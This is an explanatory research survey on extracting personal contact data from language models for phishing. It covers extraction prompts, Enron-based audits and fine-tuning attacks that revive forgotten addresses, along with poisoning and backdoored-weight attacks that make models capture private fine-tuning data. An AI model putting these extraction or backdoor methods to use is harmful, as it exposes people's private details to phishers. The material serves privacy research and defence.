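# Harvesting Personal Data from Language Models for Phishing, and the Defences Against It

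## How a language model could supply a phishing campaign

A large language model is a program trained to predict text, using a very large collection of text gathered largely from the web. Such collections contain names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and home addresses, and a trained model sometimes reproduces them. Phishers need this sort of information to reach people and to tailor messages to them so that they look less like fraud. Researchers have therefore asked whether an attacker could use a model as a source of contact details, and whether a little extra training would make it a better one.

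MITRE's *Phishing* (2020), an entry in the US non-profit's public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes all phishing as "electronically delivered social engineering", which means manipulating people by e-mail or similar channels, and gives its purpose as access to the victim's systems. Most of the definitions in *phishing*, an entry from the US standards agency NIST, instead describe posing as somebody reputable to get sensitive data, such as bank account numbers, from the recipient. In ordinary use, the word covers both purposes, as well as requests for money. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a chosen target. MITRE allows the target to be a whole company or industry, but personal data matters most when a message is written for one recipient using details about that person.

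The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person (*CHAPTER I General provisions*). Researchers usually use the term personally identifiable information (PII), and mostly test for e-mail addresses and phone numbers because a program can recognise them by their format.

### How developers train models, and who can retrain them

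Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text. The training software reduces the model's errors by adjusting the strengths of the connections inside the network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls weights. The finished model consists of these weights and a description of how they connect, and it contains no searchable copy of the training text.

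Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand legal or medical documents. Refusal training uses similar means to make a model decline certain requests. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights towards the answers they prefer. *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers use this method to stop models from answering questions about private individuals. Refusal training changes how the model responds but does not specifically remove addresses from the weights, so they can still contain an address that the model refuses to give.

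Who can fine-tune a model depends on how its developer distributes it. CFG's *Beyond the binary* defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are freely available for download and adaptation. Anyone with suitable hardware can retrain such a model in private, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall it after release. With a fine-tuning service, such as the one OpenAI opened for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains a version of its model on them, and the customer then sends questions to that version. The weights, examples and questions all stay on the provider's computers, so the provider can inspect what the customer uploads and asks.

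### From a target to a message

Take a fictitious accounts clerk, Dana Whitlock, at a fictitious manufacturer, Corrow Pumps. An attacker wants somebody at Corrow to pay a false invoice.

The attacker first chooses a person who pays invoices. The company's website or a professional network will usually supply a name and job title. MITRE's *Gather Victim Identity Information* (2020) describes employee names as easy to find and useful for working out email addresses and making lures more believable. Text that a model has memorised is a poor guide to who works in Corrow's accounts office this month, because it is always older than the model. It could still serve an attacker who does not care whom he reaches.

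Next he needs Dana's e-mail address. If it appeared on pages that the model's developer collected, the model may be able to reproduce it. But he could also find it in other ways. MITRE's companion entry on e-mail addresses lists company websites and social media among the places where attackers find them, and a colleague's address often shows the format that the whole firm uses.

The attacker then has to check that the address works. Its owner may have left the company, or the model may have invented a plausible address that belongs to nobody. Attackers can test an address against a login service, whose response sometimes reveals whether the account exists. Memorised text cannot confirm that an address is still in use, because the model's weights do not change when a company closes a mailbox. A model that mixes real addresses with invented ones gives the attacker more to check.

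The attacker next looks for details such as the name of Dana's manager, a supplier she deals with and perhaps a phone number. Memorised text could contribute some of these, particularly for people with a long public record, but an invoice fraud depends on who supplies Corrow now, and memorised text may be out of date. A model can also produce personal details that it never memorised. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) separates memorisation, the reproduction of specific training text, from inference, the derivation of personal attributes from whatever text the user supplies. Its example is a short post that mentions a roundabout, the price of tea and snacks, and a sports ceremony watched after school in 2010. A reader or a model can work out from these details that the writer probably lives in Qatar and is about thirty. An attacker who pastes Dana's public posts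 into a model may likewise learn a good deal about her, even if the model's training text never included her.

Writing the message takes general skill with language, which any capable model has whether or not its training text mentioned Dana. Sending it takes mail servers, a forged or borrowed sender identity and usually a link or an attachment. The message also has to get past the checks that receiving systems run on the sender's domain. Memorised addresses don't help with any of these requirements.

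Memorisation is therefore a concern at two steps, finding the address and learning the details, but the attacker has other places to look for both. He does have an advantage at these steps, because much of the activity happens where the target organisation cannot see it, as MITRE notes of collecting names and addresses. Corrow Pumps would have no way of noticing that somebody had asked a model about Dana.

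### Why a text predictor can retain an address

Nobody sets out to store Dana's address in a model. It can end up there because of how training measures success. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For an address *s* made of tokens *s*₁ to *s*ᵣ, following some earlier text *p*, the log-probability of the whole address is the sum over its tokens:

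$$\log \Pr(s \mid p) = \sum_{t=1}^{r} \log \Pr(s_t \mid p, s_{<t})$$

Pre-training raises this sum for the text in the collection. For most sentences, it does so because the model learns general patterns of grammar and subject matter. An odd address such as dw1974k@corrowpumps.example follows no pattern, so the model can predict it better only if training shifts the weights towards that particular string. One appearance shifts them very little, but an address in an e-mail signature that is copied into hundreds of replies shifts them in the same direction hundreds of times.

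A model can also reproduce an address reliably without assigning it a high probability. If an address has eight tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the whole address has a probability of about 0.43. But under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most likely next token, the model will print the address every time, because the correct token is the most likely one at each step.

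*The Secret Sharer* (2018) gave an early definition of unintended memorisation, in which a trained model may reveal the presence of training data that is irrelevant to its task and does not improve its accuracy. Even a model too small to store its whole training text can retain particular items. One of the paper's test models did so, although it was much smaller than the five megabytes of financial news it was trained on. Later work, summarised in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), links memorisation to the size of the model, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the preceding text in the prompt.

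### Four ways to arrive at the same address

Suppose a model prints dana.whitlock@corrowpumps.example, and the address is correct. That alone does not reveal how the model arrived at it.

A language model may supply a real email address by reproducing a passage from its training data. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, call an item memorised if some sequence in the training data, used as a prompt, makes the model produce it under greedy decoding. Their usual test prompts the model with the 50 to 200 tokens that preceded the address. This is nearly useless for attacking a particular person because, as they explain, an attacker who found that text on a public page could read the address there, and if the page is private he doesn't have the text. Reproduction matters more when the prompt is a generic request for addresses,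 which may yield real ones, although the attacker can't choose whose. Luo and colleagues treat this case separately, as extractable memorisation.

A spear phisher would want a model capable of association, which means returning Dana's address when given her name without the text that surrounded it in training. Huang and colleagues were the first to separate association from memorisation, and they found that the models of the time were much worse at association. A year later, *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that a model with 20 billion parameters did well at linking items of common knowledge but gave only about 3% of e-mail addresses and 1% of phone numbers correctly. Both studies used models that are small and old by present standards, so their figures are a starting point rather than an upper limit.

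A guess can look just like association. "Dana Whitlock" and "Corrow Pumps" together make dana.whitlock@corrowpumps.example an obvious first try, for a person or a program. Luo and colleagues call such hints cues and measure them by the overlap between the prompt *p* and the correct answer *s*, after putting both into a standard form:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string common to } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}$$

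If the prompt contains a ten-digit fax number and the correct phone number differs only in the last digit, the overlap between prompt and answer is 0.9, and a correct answer is very weak evidence that the model memorised the number. One remedy is to count correct answers only when the overlap is below a set threshold. Almost none met this condition in the models tested.

Makhlouf and colleagues instead count any address the model produces as leaked if it appears in the training data, even if the model may have guessed it from a common format, because a real person's contact detail is exposed either way. That is fair from Dana's perspective, since the message reaches her however the attacker got her address. But this count overstates what the model adds to an attack, because an attacker who knows the format can apply it without a model.

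The remaining possibility is that the assistant looked the address up. Many current assistants can search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the prompt before answering. The address then comes from a live page and may be newer than anything in the weights. Taking down the page would prevent this, at least until another copy turned up, but removing Dana from the training data would not. Anyone who tests a commercial assistant for memorised data has to switch search off, or otherwise rule it out, before drawing conclusions about training.

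### Two meanings of a privacy-stealing model

Research on models that steal personal data covers two kinds of attack with different victims, and it is hard to tell from a paper's title which kind it is about.

Chen and colleagues study an attack that tries to recover personal data a model learned in pre-training. The attacker takes a few genuine pairs of names and addresses from the pre-training text, as few as ten, and fine-tunes the model on them. The attacker hopes this will restore the model's general ability to link names with addresses, including for people the attacker knows only by name. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from undoing refusal training. A model that no longer refuses may still invent addresses, because later training has overwritten the links it once learned, and they ask whether fine-tuning can restore those links. *The New York Times* later reported a test of this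 kind on its own employees' addresses. The people at risk are those whose details were in the pre-training text.

The other attack targets data that is not in the model yet. The attacker tampers with a model, or with its training text, and waits for somebody else to add private records. Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Teach LLMs to Phish*, plant a few dozen harmless-looking sentences in the training data. If a company later fine-tunes the model on internal documents, the model is more likely to memorise the secrets in them, and the attacker only needs to be able to query the finished model. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, alter the weights of a downloadable model directly. Each of their "data traps" captures a single example during the victim's fine-tuning and then stops changing, so that further training does not overwrite the example. In *Be Cautious When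 Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025), the attacker puts a disguised model on a sharing platform, and the victim is a user who merges its weights with those of other models.

"Phishing" in these titles is a metaphor for extracting data from a model, and nobody receives a deceptive e-mail. The attacker could later use the stolen records in a real phishing campaign. Fine-tuning to recover old training text threatens Dana if a developer collected her address from the public web. Even if she has never appeared online, she is at risk from a tampered model if Corrow Pumps trains one on its own mail.

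### The Enron e-mails

Much of the evidence on both kinds of attack comes from the emails of Enron, a US energy firm that collapsed in December 2001. During its investigation, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission obtained the mailboxes of about 150 employees and made them public. The collection holds roughly 500,000 messages, though counts vary by version, and Huang and colleagues report more than 600,000.

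Researchers use this email collection because they can check a model's output against it. The messages contain real names, addresses and phone numbers, and they form part of the Pile, a public text collection on which several open-weight model families trained. When one of those models prints an address, a researcher can look up whether it was in the training text and how often. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't run the same check on those models. The emails also resemble what a company might fine-tune on, and Panda and colleagues use them that way, with made-up secrets added. Luo and colleagues drew names, addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, a public web collection on which their test models had trained, so Makhlouf and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the email collection the only public one that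 is both part of a known training set and rich in real personal data.

The Enron emails are unusual in ways that affect the results. Most company addresses follow the form firstname.lastname, so a model can produce them without having memorised any, and Huang and colleagues excluded the company's own domain for that reason. Signatures are repeated across replies, so some addresses appear far more often than an ordinary person's address would on the web. The emails are also more than twenty years old. A model that recites an Enron employee's work address has shown that it can retain one, but a phisher can't use that address because the company no longer exists.

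## How much contact data open models give up when prompted

To audit a model whose training text is public, researchers prompt it thousands of times, pick out every string in its output that looks like an email address or phone number, and search the training text for each one. Makhlouf and colleagues call a string "extracted" if it has the right format and "verified" if it also appears in the training text. They take strings only from the text the model adds, so an address already in the prompt does not count.

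Checking the extracted strings against the training data leaves far fewer confirmed contact details. In one test, GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model from 2021 with 1.3 billion parameters, received 5,000 prompts. An average run produced 1,632 different strings formatted like email addresses, but only 27 of them appeared in the Enron emails the model had trained on. Of 939 strings formatted like phone numbers, 15 appeared there. An earlier study of the same model, also with 5,000 prompts, had reported 245 email addresses without this check.

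The lookup can also miss real data. Makhlouf and colleagues compare the output with 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron part of the Pile, so they count a real address from any other part as invented. Their verified counts are therefore a lower bound.

Phone numbers are harder to recognise than email addresses, because many ten-digit strings are something else. For example, 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, looks like a phone number because it begins with a Dallas area code. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran a detector over the whole Pile and checked a sample of the matches by hand. They estimate that only about 278,000 of the 1.28 million matches for ordinary US phone numbers were genuine, against 12.6 million of 16.4 million for email addresses.

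### Early tests on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

The best-known early study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on public data. Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* explains that an attack is most harmful when the public can use a model but cannot see its training text, and that the study used GPT-2 because an experiment on a model with private training text could itself expose people.

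Schneier on Security's *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2* (2021) quotes researchers who say they generated 600,000 passages of about 200 words and inspected 1,800 to which GPT-2 assigned abnormally high probability. Of these, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data. The copied passages included 46 with people's names and 32 with contact information, such as a phone number or social media handle.

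*Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-2, given a short snippet of web text, completed one man's work address, email address, phone number and fax number, though the paper's answer to its title question is "Most likely not." A third of the passages the researchers inspected contained text copied from the training data, but they had picked passages likely to contain it. They estimate that at least 0.1% of all GPT-2's output contains long copied strings, and call this estimate very conservative.

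Those passages exposed arbitrary people, but a spear phisher targets a specific person. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo on 3,238 people whose names and email addresses they had matched in the Enron emails. Given the 200 tokens that preceded an address in the training text, the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, completed 8.80% of the addresses correctly. Given 50 tokens, it completed 5.47%. Given only the person's name, it completed 1.24% with the most successful prompt wording and at most 0.03% with any other. The successful wording imitated a layout common in the training emails, so the model was probably recalling memorised passages rather than using a general link between names and addresses.

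The model did much better when given the employer's domain and five other people's addresses there, and got 37.06% of the addresses right. But a short program that found the most common naming pattern in the same examples and applied it to the new name got 46.85% right, so an attacker with that much information would do better using the program than the model.

A larger model also produced more email addresses when prompted with the text before them than when prompted with names. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) reports that GPT-J, with six billion parameters, completed about 16% of addresses from that text. Prompts based on names yielded at most 68 addresses from any model tested.

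### Real addresses from prompts that name nobody

An attacker who does not need to reach particular people can extract email addresses without knowing any names or surrounding text. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-J 5,000 times with an email template that had every field empty and no words from any real message. Averaged over three runs, the output contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, or about one for every 13 prompts. They suggest that this probably works because an empty email resembles the beginning of the emails in the training text.

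Knowing some of the training text barely helped extract addresses. Prompts using the opening words of real training emails yielded 413 addresses per run, not many more than the empty outline. Sentences that led up to an address yielded 114. The training text helped more with phone numbers, with the opening words yielding 180 per run compared with 76 for the empty outline.

GPT-J printed 4,963 different address-like strings, of which only 374 (7.5%) were verified as real Enron addresses. Some of the others may be real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile. But an attacker without the training text cannot tell which strings are real, and would have to test about 13 of them to find each Enron address.

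Makhlouf and colleagues ran the same tests on seven models and collected 315,000 outputs in all. These contained 1,843 (2.1%) of the Enron email addresses in the training text and 1,091 (4.0%) of the phone numbers.

### Repetition and model size

Most of the recovered addresses appeared many times in the training data. The table shows how the share of addresses that Makhlouf and colleagues recovered changes with the number of appearances.

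| Appearances in the training text | Email addresses | Recovered | Share of addresses recovered | Share of phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phone numbers: 14–45) | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phone numbers: 46 or more) | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% | 26.3% |

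Addresses that appear 14 times or more make up a fifth of the addresses but 83% of those recovered. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-Neo. The median address in their set appeared 6 times in the training text, but the median address that the model completed from surrounding text appeared nearly 30 times. Removing repeated text before training should therefore help the people who are most exposed. Repetition is not strictly necessary, though. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* describes a long random identifier that GPT-2 reproduced even though it occurs in only one training document.

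Some of the hits in the first rows of the table may be lucky guesses. If the models had memorised those items, the rate should rise between one appearance and five, but for phone numbers it hardly does. A company's phone numbers often share their first six digits, which leaves only 10,000 possible endings, so a model that has learned the shared digits will sometimes produce a real number by chance. If chance recovered 1.5% of all the phone numbers, however often they appeared, it would account for about 400 of the 1,091 recovered. A chance rate of 0.3% for email addresses would account for about 260 of the 1,843. These are rough estimates, but chance of this kind cannot explain why the models recovered more than a quarter of the most repeated items.

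Model size also matters a great deal. The Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can compare sizes with little else changing. Prompted with the empty outline, the model with 70 million parameters printed one real address per run, while the versions with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion printed 6, 88 and 263. The verified share of the addresses printed also rose, from 0.3% in the smallest model to 4.1% in the largest. Makhlouf and colleagues found no consistent difference between models of similar size from different families.

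### Contact details from the wider web

The Enron emails are an unusual source, so it matters whether models also retain contact details from ordinary web pages and documents. Subramani and colleagues collected 483 hand-checked items from across the Pile and prompted Pythia models with up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the 160-million-parameter model reproduced 2.7%.

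The larger model reproduced 19.6% of the email addresses but only 3.3% of the ordinary US phone numbers. The phone figure is very uncertain because it represents just two numbers out of 61. Subramani and colleagues also score partial matches, and report an average similarity of 0.34 between the output and the correct answer when the prompt is only ten tokens long. They take this as a sign that models memorise personal information "rampantly". A partial match can reveal something, such as the country in an email address's ending, but a phisher needs the complete address to send mail to it.

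Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, used a much larger set, drawn from the web pages in the Pile. It contains 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers, each with the 200 tokens before it. GPT-J completed 15.5% of the email addresses, 16.5% of the phone numbers and 11.3% of the handles. The longer prompts and larger sample may explain why the phone number results differ so much from those of Subramani and colleagues. Nazare and colleagues write that models leak Twitter handles at far higher rates than email addresses, and email addresses at higher rates than phone numbers, but GPT-J's rates are in the reverse order. The raw English counts follow the stated order for six of the seven models, but the set also contains three times as many handles as phone numbers.

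They mainly tested whether a model that had read a passage in English would complete it in another language. A separate model translated the passages into French, German, Italian and Spanish. To check that the tested models had not already read the translations, they searched the web for 200 translations for each type of data and found no matches. The table gives the number of correct completions for three of the seven models.

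| Model | Addresses, English prompt | Addresses, Spanish prompt | Phone numbers, English prompt | Phone numbers, Spanish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 726 | 108 | 495 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 329 | 187 | 388 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 328 | 227 | 285 | 61 |

Translating the prompts reduced extraction much less for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, two multilingual models from 2024, than for GPT-J, which trained mainly on English. Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual models store memorised details in a form partly independent of language. If so, a privacy test in English alone would miss some ways to extract those details.

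The models may have guessed some of the addresses rather than memorised them. Names and employers usually survive translation, so a model that guessed an address from them in English could guess it again in Spanish. Phone numbers cannot be guessed from a name, and the models were much less likely to still give the correct number after translation. But guessing does not easily explain the effect of rewording the passages. Rewording them in English, with the meaning intact, cut the number of correct addresses and handles to between a quarter and a third, and rewording them in another language cut it to about a tenth. If the models had relied only on names, the rest of the wording should have mattered less, so they were probably drawing on memorised text as well. An attacker without the original wording would therefore obtain correspondingly few contact details.

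### When the prompt gives the answer away

Luo and colleagues tried to measure how much apparent leakage is guesswork of this sort. They tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers from training text in 32 languages, giving each model the 100 tokens that preceded each one. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 527 of the email addresses (1.08%) and 118 of the phone numbers (0.23%).

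They then gave each item a cue score, the measure of overlap between prompt and answer described earlier. For an email address they score the part before the @ sign, *ℓ*, separately from the domain without its ending, *d*, and average the two scores by length:

$$c_{\text{email}}(s,p) = \frac{|\ell|\,c(\ell,p) + |d|\,c(d,p)}{|\ell| + |d|}$$

In this example, the prompt contains only the surname Whitlock and the employer Corrow Pumps. The table shows the score for three details that might belong to Dana Whitlock. As in Luo and colleagues' work, the scoring ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation.

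| Correct answer | Shared with the prompt | Cue score |
|---|---|---|
| whitlock@corrowpumps.example | all 8 characters before the @ sign and all 11 of the domain | 19/19 = 1.00 |
| dw1974k@corrowpumps.example | 1 of 7 characters before the @ sign and all 11 of the domain | 12/18 = 0.67 |
| 202-555-0142 | none of the 10 digits | 0/10 = 0 |

A model can print whitlock@corrowpumps.example even if the address was not in its training data, by combining the surname and company name in the prompt. The phone number can't be worked out from the prompt, so a model that prints all ten digits correctly has very probably memorised them.

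Most of the hits in the study looked guessable from the prompt. The average cue was 0.90 for email addresses the largest model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical number in the prompt, and half came from French text, where such near-duplicates were common. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with a cue below 0.5, the hit rate fell almost to zero in every language. The few remaining hits included a Belarusian email address with a cue of 0 and an English phone number with a cue of 0.20.

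Prompts containing only a name worked even less often. The largest model produced the right email address for about 0.06% of them. Across the models, roughly 80% of the correct addresses were at Gmail, usually with the owner's name before the @ sign. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and each prompt included an email address containing the number's digits.

Luo and colleagues also repeated the tests on 16,826 items that were not in the training text. At each level of cue, the hit rate was almost the same as for items that were. The models could not have memorised the items missing from their training text, so this is strong evidence that the hits in these models came from cues, with hardly any memorisation.

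The models' confidence would not help an attacker separate real details from invented ones, because the probability a model assigned to an address rose with the cue whether or not the address had been in its training text. Luo and colleagues also tested seven established methods for detecting whether a model had trained on an item, plus one variant of their own. All eight did little better than chance.

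Cues can also complicate research on whether fine-tuning brings back forgotten addresses. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), for example, derives each person's name from the address itself in its main test.

### How much of the leakage is guesswork

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies largely mistook guessing for memorisation, and that the practical risk is limited. Their evidence is good for their own models, but there are reasons to doubt that these conclusions hold as strongly for others.

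One reason is that a limit on the cue score can exclude a memorised address. Nobody could guess dw1974k from Dana's surname and employer, yet the company's domain alone raises the score to 0.67, so a limit of 0.5 would leave the address out of the count. Some of the sharp drop under low cues may come from the limit. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on the Enron emails, where correct addresses had an average cue score of 0.77 and incorrect ones 0.55. The gap is smaller than in their multilingual models, and an address that scores 0.77 can still have a part nobody could guess.

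Comparing items a model has seen with similar ones it has not seen avoids this problem. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a statistical test. They gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and asked for the next ten tokens. It reproduced them exactly for 7.54% of the passages in its training text and 1.84% of passages from after its training ended, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictable text. When it had to reproduce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Email addresses are short, so they are prone to the same false alarms. But Cooper and colleagues stress that an item failing the test may still be memorised, because a different prompt might extract it.

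Huang and colleagues made a simple comparison of this kind in 2022, using GPT-Neo. Their best name-only prompt recovered 1.24% of addresses in the training text and 0.19% of addresses that were not in it, so guessing explains perhaps a sixth of the hits. GPT-Neo had evidently retained some information about these people, whereas Luo and colleagues' models showed almost no sign of having done so. Repetition may account for the difference, because the addresses Huang and colleagues tested appeared an average of 26 times in the training text.

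Makhlouf and colleagues drew 374 addresses from GPT-J using prompts that contained no name or employer, so cues in the prompt cannot explain these addresses either. The model may still have guessed some of them, for instance by writing a name and then building an address from it in the usual company format. But it would have had to retain the name and the company's domain from training.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test, asking their models for lists of addresses without naming anyone, and called the leakage negligible. Their largest model produced 140 real addresses in 640,000 outputs, while GPT-J produced 374 in 5,000. The heavy repetition in the Enron emails, along with prompts that resembled the training text, probably again explains much of the difference. Yield seems to depend so much on training data that neither figure is a reliable estimate for another model.

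Tests that take only one answer per prompt can also miss memorised text. Luo and colleagues' hit rates for surrounding text and names count only the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most likely next token, but an attacker can ask repeatedly and collect less likely answers. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) describe a passage from *The Great Gatsby* for which one Llama model's single most likely continuation differed slightly from the book, yet the model would give the exact words about one time in seven. When they also counted near-matches, the share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. Near-matches matter less for contact data, since one wrong character usually makes an address useless.

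A phisher can use an email address that a model has guessed, but the model adds little if a naming rule would give the same address. It is more useful when it produces addresses of people the phisher had never heard of, or addresses that no rule would produce. Those cases depend most on the model having memorised something.

The present risk is uncertain because the tested models are old. GPT-Neo and GPT-J date from 2021, and the largest model in Luo and colleagues' study has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The effect of size suggests that newer models could retain more personal data, but better-prepared training text could reduce the amount. OLMo's developers, for example, filtered personal information from its training data. In Nazare and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B each completed about 7% of the English addresses, less than half of GPT-J's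 rate, but neither developer has confirmed that its model trained on those passages.

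## Does fine-tuning bring back personal data a model seemed to have forgotten?

The audits described so far tested models as their developers released them. An attacker who can fine-tune a model might extract more personal data from it. If a model was trained on Dana Whitlock's address but no longer gives it when asked, some trace of the address may remain in the weights, and a little more training might make the model give it again.

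### Why low recall does not prove deletion

Forgetting is a side effect of training. Each batch of text adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on that batch, and a change that helps with a page about football may also make the model less likely to produce Dana's address. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked the error on memorised passages while the Pythia models trained. For passages with many copies in the training text, they found that the rest of the text tended to push the weights in a direction that increased this error. They think this is why a model needs so many copies to retain such a passage.

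The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models are more likely to forget examples seen early in training than those seen later, which could protect people whose details appeared early. But it also says that in the worst case, a model might retain data indefinitely.

A recall test cannot distinguish an address the model has lost from one it narrowly fails to output. Suppose a model used to give dw1974k@corrowpumps.example correctly. Later training changes only its prediction of the first token, so that the right token now has a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one has 0.45. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs a wrong address every time, and a researcher records a failure. But a very small change to the weights would make the right token more likely than the wrong one and bring back the whole address.

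In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and other models on the result. At regular intervals they saved a copy of the model and gave it 25,000 prompts of random web text. During this ordinary training, some addresses disappeared from the output and later came back. Others first appeared well after the model had trained on them, while it was training on other people's addresses. Borkar and colleagues call this delayed appearance assisted memorisation, and in their settings it made up as much as a third of the memorisation they found.

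Text containing the same names usually triggered the late appearance of an address. Borkar and colleagues took 177 addresses that appeared late, removed the text that shared names with them from the preceding stretch of training, and repeated that stretch. Only 10 of the addresses then appeared. The experiment does not settle whether the overlapping text revived a memory or helped the model guess the address, since a model that has just read a common first name many times may combine it with a common surname and a Gmail ending. In either case, an audit that finds no leaks in one version of a model is weak evidence that the next version will not leak.

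### How the experiments work

Nobody outside the company can check what a commercial model once knew, so researchers reproduce the forgetting in a small open model. They train it on a known list of name-address pairs, then on unrelated text, usually Wikipedia articles, until it gives few of the addresses correctly. Next they fine-tune it briefly on a handful of pairs and ask it for the addresses of people on the original list who were not in that handful. A correct answer cannot have come directly from the fine-tuning examples, although the model may still have guessed it from the name.

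The design makes the memory somewhat artificial. The model learns the pairs through concentrated training shortly before the test, whereas in real pre-training an address may appear a few times in a huge amount of other text. Chen and colleagues, who ran the best-known experiment of this kind, acknowledge that the simulation may affect their results.

They used three sizes of GPT-2 and three datasets: the Enron emails, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and records that include US social security numbers. After the Wikipedia stage, they fine-tuned each model on 30 real pairs. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has about 1.6 billion parameters. The numbers of correct answers are calculated from the percentages.

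| What the model had to supply | People tested | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, all Enron data | 10,097 | 0.11% | 35.19% | 11 and 3,553 |
| Email address outside Enron's domain | 3,283 | 0.19% | 3.71% | 6 and 122 |
| Place linked to a person in a judgment | 4,518 | 0.22% | 6.16% | 10 and 278 |
| Social security number of a named user | 1,618 | 0.06% | 2.08% | 1 and 34 |

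### How much of the rise is recovery

Most of the rise to 35% came from Enron's own addresses, which usually follow a pattern based on the employee's name. Chen and colleagues say this may exaggerate the result, so they added the test on outside addresses. If the model did equally well on outside addresses in both tests, it must have got about half of the company's own addresses right, close to the 47% that Huang and colleagues' pattern-copying program achieved at other employers.

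The scores before fine-tuning may also be low because a model just trained on many Wikipedia articles doesn't respond to a name with an email address, even one it hasn't forgotten. Chen and colleagues put example pairs in the prompt, which shows the model what sort of answer to give without changing its weights. On GPT-2 Large, five examples raised the score for all Enron addresses from 0.07% to 18.11%, more than half of what fine-tuning on 20 pairs achieved (31.67%). So a good part of the apparent recovery needed no change to the model. For addresses outside the company, the prompts never scored above 0.40%, while fine-tuning reached 2.13%.

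Fine-tuning on a single pair reached 15.47% on the Enron addresses, compared with 30.61% for ten pairs and 32.10% for thirty. One pair contains almost no information about other people, but it shows the model that an address should follow a name. The examples also steer the answers, whether or not they are true. After fine-tuning on 50 pairs that all had Yahoo addresses, nearly 90% of the model's answers were yahoo.com addresses.

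The social security numbers are the best evidence in the table that fine-tuning can restore something the model had memorised. A username gives no clue to a nine-digit number, so guessing would almost never succeed. Unless a few numbers recur in many records, the model must have retained at least some of the 34 it got right. An attacker would still receive about 47 wrong numbers for each correct one. The places are weaker evidence because the model could have guessed some of them: a surname often suggests a country, and the court hears cases from a limited number of states.

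Chen and colleagues held back half of each collection from training, but they give no score for the people in that half. Testing the model on them would have shown how much of each reported score came from guessing.

They also tried the attack without naming anyone, replacing the identifying detail with random strings and collecting the people's names that the model produced, although names alone are of little use to a phisher. With 10,000 such queries, the largest model produced 1.22% of the names in the Enron data after fine-tuning, up from 0.08% before. The share of its answers that were genuine rose only slightly, from 15.52% to 16.48%.

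### Comparing the layers of a model

Chen and colleagues examined the internal workings of the smallest GPT-2 to explain why fine-tuning works. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it on. Centred kernel alignment scores how similarly a given layer represents the same inputs in two models, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical representations.

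The researchers compared the model's layers at three stages: after it had learned the pairs, after the Wikipedia training, and after fine-tuning on about 0.1% of the pairs. As inputs, they used pairs left out of the fine-tuning. The Wikipedia training changed most layers only a little and the last layer the most. Fine-tuning then brought nearly all the layers back close to their original state. The layers recovered less when the fine-tuning examples were real pairs that the model had never trained on, and the later layers recovered least when the examples were random strings.

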